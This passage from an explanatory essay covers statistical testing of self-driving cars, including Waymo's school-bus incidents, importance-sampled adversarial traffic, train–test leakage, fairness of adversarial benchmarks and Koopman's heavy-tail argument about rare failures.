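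Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A citation requires a camera on the bus and police who act on the footage, so having no citations is weaker evidence of improvement than having no violations. But at the rate of the two months after mid-November, Austin alone would have produced about ten more tickets in the school months since March. The probability of none would then be e to the power −10, or less than 1 in 20,000. If Waymo's statement is accurate and the district kept ticketing as before, Waymo's cars almost certainly pass stopped buses there less often than they did last winter. Better software, better instructions for remote assistants, or routes that avoid school buses could explain this.

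NHTSA intends to determine what caused the incidents that followed the fix, but had published no conclusion by mid-November. If cars still drove on because their software classified them as obstructing a bus, the remedy failed. If they could not detect the stop arm, or a remote assistant gave them the wrong answer, the remedy may have worked as Waymo described but left other faults uncorrected.

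## Testing a system after its failures have been collected

The number of failures alone doesn't show how often a system fails in use. For Waymo's school bus incidents, the number of encounters with school buses was missing. After a deliberate search for failures, testers know how many tests they ran, but they chose those tests because they expected the system to have trouble with them, so the failure rate can be thousands of times the rate in use.

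### Correcting for the choice of tests

Let p(x) again be the share of real use in condition x, and f(x) the probability that the system fails there. The failure rate in use is the sum of p(x) × f(x) over all conditions. Testers who instead draw x with probability q(x) will on average measure the sum of q(x) × f(x). This is higher than the failure rate in use if they favour conditions where the system fails more often.

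Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test an importance weight, w(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x). After n tests, the estimated failure rate in use is

(1 ÷ n) × [w(x₁)F₁ + w(x₂)F₂ + … + w(xₙ)Fₙ],

where F is 1 for a failed test and 0 for a passed one. The expected value of each term is the sum of q(x) × [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × f(x). The q(x) cancels and leaves the sum of p(x) × f(x), which is the rate in use. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true rate if the testers repeated the whole series of tests many times.

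The cancellation fails where q(x) is zero. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) requires q(x) to be above zero wherever a case can both occur and end in a failure. Testers must also know q(x) for every test. Many search programs move from one near miss to the next without fixed probabilities, so this method cannot convert their results into a rate.

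Suppose region A, low sun on a wet road, makes up 0.1% of the city car's use, and the car fails in 10% of cases there. Everywhere else it fails in one case in a million. The testers run 1,000 tests and draw half of them from region A.

| | Region A | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Failure rate | 10% | 0.0001% |
| Tests | 500 | 500 |
| Weight of each test | 0.002 | 1.998 |
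| Expected failures | 50 | 0.0005 |

About 50 of the 1,000 tests fail, a raw rate of 5%. Weighting each failure by 0.002 gives an estimated rate of 50 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001, close to the true rate of 0.000101. Random sampling would need about 550,000 tests to measure region A's contribution as precisely.

The missing millionth comes from the roughly 1 in 2,000 repetitions in which a test outside region A fails. The failed test's weight of 1.998 adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is then about 20 times too high. The other repetitions average 0.0001, slightly below the true rate.

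### A region nobody suspected

Adding region B, smoke across the road, raises the true failure rate to about 0.00035, because smoke makes up 0.05% of use and the car fails in it half the time. The testers don't know about smoke, so they run the same 1,000 tests as before.

Each of the 500 tests outside region A has a probability of about 0.00025 of being in smoke and failing. The probability that none does is (1 − 0.00025)^500, or about 88%. In that case, the estimate stays near 0.0001, less than a third of the true rate. In the other 12% of cases, usually one test fails in smoke and the estimate rises to about 0.0021, six times the true rate. The formula is still unbiased, but a single series of tests will almost never give an estimate close to the true rate.

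By the 3/n rule, 500 tests without a failure outside region A show only that the failure rate there is below about 0.6%, which is 60 times the overall estimate of 0.0001. The testers would need about 12,000 tests outside region A for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in smoke. Further tests in region A would make the estimate look more precise without bringing it closer to the true rate.

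### Traffic that misbehaves at chosen moments

A drive through traffic involves thousands of decisions by other drivers, so testers have to choose which to skew. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) skewed very few. They first built a model of natural traffic from recordings of people driving on dry Michigan highways in daylight. Every second, each simulated car chose either one of two lane changes or one of 31 levels of acceleration, picking each option as often as human drivers had in similar situations.

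For each nearby car, a program multiplied the natural frequency of every manoeuvre by the estimated probability that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. The testers treated that car's software as unknown, so they used a simple stand-in for it to estimate this probability. The nearby car whose products had the highest total became the adversary for that step. It chose its manoeuvre as a normal driver would with probability ε, and otherwise in proportion to the products. Including normal driving keeps q above zero for every manoeuvre possible in natural traffic and limits the weight of any single manoeuvre to 1/ε. As a result, a poor stand-in wastes tests but does not bias the estimated crash rate.

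Feng and colleagues altered only about 1.5% to 1.7% of the manoeuvres near the car under test. A test's weight is the product of the weights of all its altered manoeuvres, so if they had altered hundreds per test, a few tests with very large weights would have dominated the result.

One of the two driving programs tested had an accident in 4.6% of its 400-metre tests. After weighting, the estimate was one accident in 1.54 million miles, or about 1 in 6 million tests. The raw rate was therefore nearly 300,000 times too high.

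The 2023 study replaced the handmade rule with a neural network that learned which action a nearby car should take and when. Almost all moments of driving are harmless and give such a network nothing to learn from, so the team removed them from the training data and joined the dangerous ones together. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The reward during training favoured traffic that would make the final estimate less variable, rather than traffic that would cause as many crashes as possible.

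| Test | Tests needed in natural traffic | Tests needed in skewed traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first driving program, 400 m of highway | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021, second driving program, 400 m of highway | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| 2023, two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2023, three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| 2023, German roundabout | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
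| 2023, real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| 2023, real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the tests in the last two rows of the table, a real Lincoln drove around an empty track while its computer received simulated traffic, so its crashes were virtual. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the university's own account, reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles in its text, which is a factor of 10,000, but a factor of 1,000 in its headline. Both factors are within the table's range.

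All the figures are for the same precision, a 90% confidence interval that extends 30% either side of the estimate. Random sampling reaches this after about 30 crashes, because (1.645 ÷ 0.3)² is about 30. With importance sampling, testers calculate the interval from the observed failures and their weights, so it can't account for a region where nothing has failed yet. The 1,000 tests of the city car would usually meet this criterion, with an interval of about 22% either side of 0.0001, even though smoke had made the true rate three and a half times as high.

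Feng and colleagues guarded against this in simulation by running about 234 million tests in natural traffic. The weighted crash rates agreed with the natural ones, both overall and for each type of crash, which is convincing evidence for their two-lane highway. Nobody could check the result of the 117 track tests the same way, because that would have meant driving 21 million tests on the tracks.

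The 2023 study varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road but left weather and other conditions for later work, so smoke could not have affected any of these results.

### A newer assessment of the same kind

The University of Michigan group has since turned the method into a proposed third-party test. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate a car's ability to handle each of a list of situations, such as a vehicle cutting in, from its crash rate, which a single score would mix up. The car fails a situation if it has any collision. These pass-or-fail tests deliberately ignore how often a situation occurs, and the group draws no crash rate from them. It estimates the crash rate in a separate test with skewed traffic, using importance weights to correct for the skew.

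A car that passes every test of a situation may still fail in a variation that wasn't tested. Liu and colleagues assume that a car which passes one case will probably pass similar ones, but that the cases must be more alike when they are harder. They therefore space hard cases more closely, and leave out those in which no car could avoid a crash. The assumption is reasonable for a car that brakes more or less smoothly, but weaker for a neural network that can recognise a pedestrian in one frame and miss her in the next.

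Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried both parts of the test on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. In simulation, the system passed 6 of 14 situations. When a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of cases. From about 3,500 laps of simulated city streets with skewed traffic, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan.

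At that rate, natural traffic would produce the 30 crashes needed for the same precision in about 10,000 miles, a short distance for a simulator. The assessment is therefore a weaker demonstration than the earlier studies of how to measure rare events, but a more useful one of how to find faults. In one case, when another car edged into a roundabout, Autoware replanned its path, then stopped and stayed there. The fault appeared only when the two cars were in particular positions relative to each other, and the developers fixed it after the group reported it. Liu and colleagues present the faults they found as previously unknown, but they note that Autoware's manual already described one of them. In that one, the software ignores red lights when it predicts what other cars will do.

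The estimate also depends on the simulated traffic, because it is unbiased only for the p(x) that the testers put in. The 21 million tests in the last row of the table imply about one crash in 700,000 tests for Autoware at Mcity, the university's test site. The 2026 estimate for the same site is one crash in about 330 miles. No plausible test length would make the two rates agree. The software version, the route and the traffic model had all changed, and the published figures don't show which of these mattered most.

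To get p(x) right, Liu and colleagues made their simulated drivers occasionally overlook other cars, and adjusted how often until simulated human traffic crashed at a realistic rate. It reached 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement shows that the adjustment worked, but it is not independent evidence that the near misses are realistic. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, an earlier paper on the group's traffic models, warns that people may also drive differently around an automated car, in which case recordings of ordinary traffic would give the wrong p(x).

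The group also gave Autoware the true positions of all objects instead of sensor data, both in simulation and on the track. Autoware's crash rate therefore excludes crashes caused by failing to detect an object. The group names this gap between simulation and reality as one of the main unsolved problems.

### How found failures leak into the test

After collecting failures, developers want to use them for both training and testing. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) requires test data produced independently of the training data. The test data may include cases chosen to check a particular point, which would be out of place in training. If the system fails the test, developers go back to collect more data or train again, and the failures they found tend to enter both sets at this stage.

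The simplest leak between training and test data comes from splitting frames at random. Suppose the city car filmed one fire as a sequence of frames, and a program randomly puts 80% of frames into the training set and 20% into the test set. A test frame from the middle of the sequence has two neighbours that look almost the same. The chance that at least one of them is in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96%, so the detector can pass the test by memorizing that fire.

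Near-copies of training clips in a test set can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 90 of 100 smoke clips in the test are near-copies, and the detector handles 99% of these but only half of the 10 clips of new fires. It still scores about 94%.

Data can leak between training and test sets even when no image appears in both. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Bosch engineers Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out that two recordings from the same part of a city may not be independent. They cite the street-scene dataset Cityscapes as a safer arrangement because it keeps all the images of a city in the same set. Simulated failures need similar care, because a search program may return 200 versions of one crash in which the pedestrian's steps differ by centimetres. Statements that one writer has produced with the same trick also need this care.

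Developers can also contaminate a test set without training on it, by using it too often. Suppose they test 20 versions of a detector on the same 200 hidden cases, and every version has a true failure rate of 10%. If chance affects each result independently, the best of the 20 will show a failure rate of about 6%. In practice, similar versions have correlated results, so the effect is smaller. Abrecht and colleagues cite research in which such reuse could make measured performance unreliable, though it did not necessarily lead developers to choose a worse model. They recommend a test set that the developers never see, though even a hidden set reveals a little information each time someone reports a score on it.

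### A protocol for each release

The remedy is to label each failure, before splitting the data, with its source event (the particular fire, drive, simulated starting situation or writer it came from) and its scenario family (such as "pedestrian hidden by smoke"). Every copy inherits both labels, including mirrored images, paraphrases and simulated reconstructions. Developers then assign whole events and families to a set, rather than individual frames.

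| Set | Contents | In training? | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training finds | Most events from most families | Yes | None about the finished system |
| Held-out events | Other events from the same families | No | Does the repair work in a new fire? |
| Held-out families | Every event from a few families | No | Did training help with other kinds of hazard? |
| Regression set | Failures that developers have repaired | Often | Has an old failure returned? |
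| Fresh search | Failures found in the finished version | Only for the next release | What goes wrong now? |
| Fresh random sample | Cases drawn from the operational distribution | Only for the next release | How often does it fail in use? |

Holding out a whole family of dangerous cases would leave the released car without training on a known hazard. To avoid this, developers can first train a trial version without the family, measure how well it performs on the family, and then train the release version on everything. The result comes from the trial version, so it is evidence about the training method and only indirectly about the release version.

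The regression set is needed because later changes can undo repairs. Waymo's cars already had features for yielding to school buses when a change to the prediction software made some cars fail to yield. A regression set that included stopped buses with active signals might have caught this before the August release, if the test reproduced the prediction error.

Developers should expect a system to pass the entire regression set, since they have already repaired every case in it, so a perfect result doesn't estimate the failure rate in use. A perfect result is also less reassuring if the system behaves differently from run to run. Liu and colleagues ran each of their pass-or-fail cases three times and failed the system on a case if any run ended in a collision. If a fault has returned but causes a crash in only 20% of runs, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all be crash-free, and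 about an 11% chance that ten will be. Developers should run some repaired cases far more than three times, and should test every repaired case with a few variants kept out of training, so that the system can't pass by memorizing the original.

Each release needs a fresh search for failures because hazardous regions move when the system changes, and old failures show where the previous version was weak. The search should have the same computing budget for each release so that the results are comparable, and at least part of it should use a method that the developers haven't trained the system against. If the search finds 12 failures where it found 30 before, the system has probably become harder to break by that method, but this doesn't mean that it fails 60% less often in use.

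Only the random sample can support a claim about the system's performance in use that doesn't depend on a list of hazards. By the 3/n rule, it also needs the most tests, and a team that releases software every month can't run millions of real trips for each release. The team can run most of the sample in simulation, or test known hazards more often and correct for this with importance weights, but it should keep a generous share of the tests unskewed to cover hazards it doesn't know about.

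### Unfair comparisons between systems

An adversarial test set favours other systems over the one that was attacked to collect it. Suppose two pedestrian detectors, X and Y, each miss 100 of the same 10,000 pedestrians, and 40 of the misses are shared. On a test set of X's misses, X scores 0% and Y scores 60%. On a test set of Y's misses, the scores are reversed, although the detectors are equally good.

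The scores of RoBERTa and XLNet on statements written to fool RoBERTa showed a milder form of this effect. Phang and colleagues also reported it in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. The same bias arises when a company compares two software releases. If X is the old release and Y the new one, the developers can truthfully announce that Y handles 60% of all known failures, even though Y also has 60 failures that X didn't have and that are missing from the test set.

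Samuel Bowman and George Dahl objected more broadly in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, also from 2021, that adversarial test sets ensure low scores for current models but obscure the abilities a benchmark should measure. A set can be hard because of unusual wording or doubtful labels, so a model that does well on it may not be better at understanding language. They preferred better-designed tests with more reliable labels and more examples.

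There is still a good case for adversarial benchmarks. When two strong systems both score 99% on an ordinary test, the few cases that separate them are hard to distinguish from noise, and the scores don't show what the systems still get wrong. Some weaknesses are also shared between models. The RoBERTa model that no writer had attacked still did worse than guessing on the later rounds of adversarial statements. And a developer who wants to repair a single system doesn't need a benchmark that ranks systems fairly.

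To rank systems, testers can attack each one with equal effort and combine the failures they find. In the example, the combined set has 160 pedestrians and each detector misses 100 of them, so the detectors tie, as they should. Lee and colleagues did something similar when they searched both for encounters in which only ACAS X failed and for encounters in which only TCAS failed. The method becomes awkward when a new system arrives later, because the set contains no failures collected from it until someone attacks it too.

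### When most of the risk lies in rare kinds of failure

Finding and repairing failures reduces risk quickly if a few kinds of failure cause most of the harm. Philip Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that surprises on the road may instead have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of them come from a huge number of extremely rare kinds. If so, fixing failures as they occur in driving may never make the car safe enough.

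Suppose three versions of the city car each fail 100 times per million trips, for different reasons. Suppose also that developers repair every kind of failure as soon as it first occurs, and that every repair works perfectly.

| Causes of the failures | Kinds repaired after 1 million trips | Failures per million trips after that | After 10 million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds, each causing 10 failures per million trips | 10 | less than 0.01 | practically 0 |
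| 10 kinds causing 5 each, and 50,000 kinds that each occur once in a billion trips | about 60 | 50.3 | 49.5 |
| 100,000 kinds that each occur once in a billion trips | about 100 | 99.9 | 99.0 |

In the middle row, the failure rate halves in the first million trips but barely improves over the next nine million. This row is the most misleading, because a developer who extended the early trend would expect the remaining failures to disappear soon. In the bottom row, halving the failure rate would take about 690 million trips and 50,000 repairs.

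Results on the regression set would look excellent in all three cases. Importance weighting does not solve the problem either, because testers can skew their sample only towards hazards that they can anticipate or that their model of the car can predict. Each rare kind of hazard is a much smaller version of region B.

The argument depends on each repair removing only one kind of failure. If a repair also fixed 100 related kinds, the first 100 repairs in the bottom row would remove about 10% of the risk instead of 0.1%. Some repairs plausibly do this. A car that slows down for any large object it can't identify will cope with carnival floats, fallen trees and escaped horses without separate training on each. Whether failures are related in this way depends on how the system works inside and may not be visible from the outside, so two scenes that look alike to an engineer may need separate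 repairs.

It may also be wrong to call many failures rare. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Cars spend most of their time in ordinary conditions, so many crashes will happen there even if the risk per mile is low. The finding is still a reason to test ordinary driving thoroughly as well. It doesn't refute Koopman, because a scene that looks ordinary to a police officer may still be rare for the network.

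Developers can get some idea of which row applies to them from their own failure records. If 95 of the first 100 independent failures in random use are of kinds that have occurred only once, the Good-Turing estimate implies that about 95% of future failures will be of new kinds. If most failures are repeats, repairing them will prevent many future failures. The estimate depends on how finely developers divide failures into kinds. Failures that a single repair would fix should count as one kind.

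### Monitoring in operation

A fleet in operation provides a very large sample from the true operational distribution, which the tests lacked. If each earlier test corresponds to one trip, a fleet making 10,000 trips a day would have two or three failures daily from the smoke in region B, whereas the 1,000 tests most likely showed none. Abrecht and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring in the field, both to check their risk estimates and to find new risks as the world changes. They mention electric scooters, which are absent from many datasets and would generally be classified as pedestrians by a detector.

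But these failures happen to real people, so monitoring is a poor substitute for tests that could have found them earlier. Developers can reduce the harm by starting with a small fleet, keeping a safety driver on board, or counting near misses, which are far more common than crashes. Monitoring also has to detect the failure, and a car that never detected a pedestrian won't report that it failed to. In the bottom row of the table, even perfect monitoring would find 100 different failures per million trips and leave the risk almost unchanged.

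Koopman concluded that a car needs to detect when it can't interpret a situation, so that it can stay safe without having encountered that situation before. If the car could detect half of all surprises and slow down in time to prevent the failure, the rate in the bottom row would immediately drop from 100 to 50 per million trips, the same reduction that 50,000 separate repairs would achieve.

A neural network that fails in surprising situations also has difficulty recognising them. Abrecht and colleagues warn that a network's confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right, and becomes a worse one on inputs unlike the training data. A monitor that reacts to everything unfamiliar would also stop the car for harmless carnival floats. Developers therefore have to test the monitor as they would any other learned part. They can use held-out families of hazards to check whether it detects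 new kinds, and a random sample of ordinary trips to measure how often it stops the car unnecessarily.
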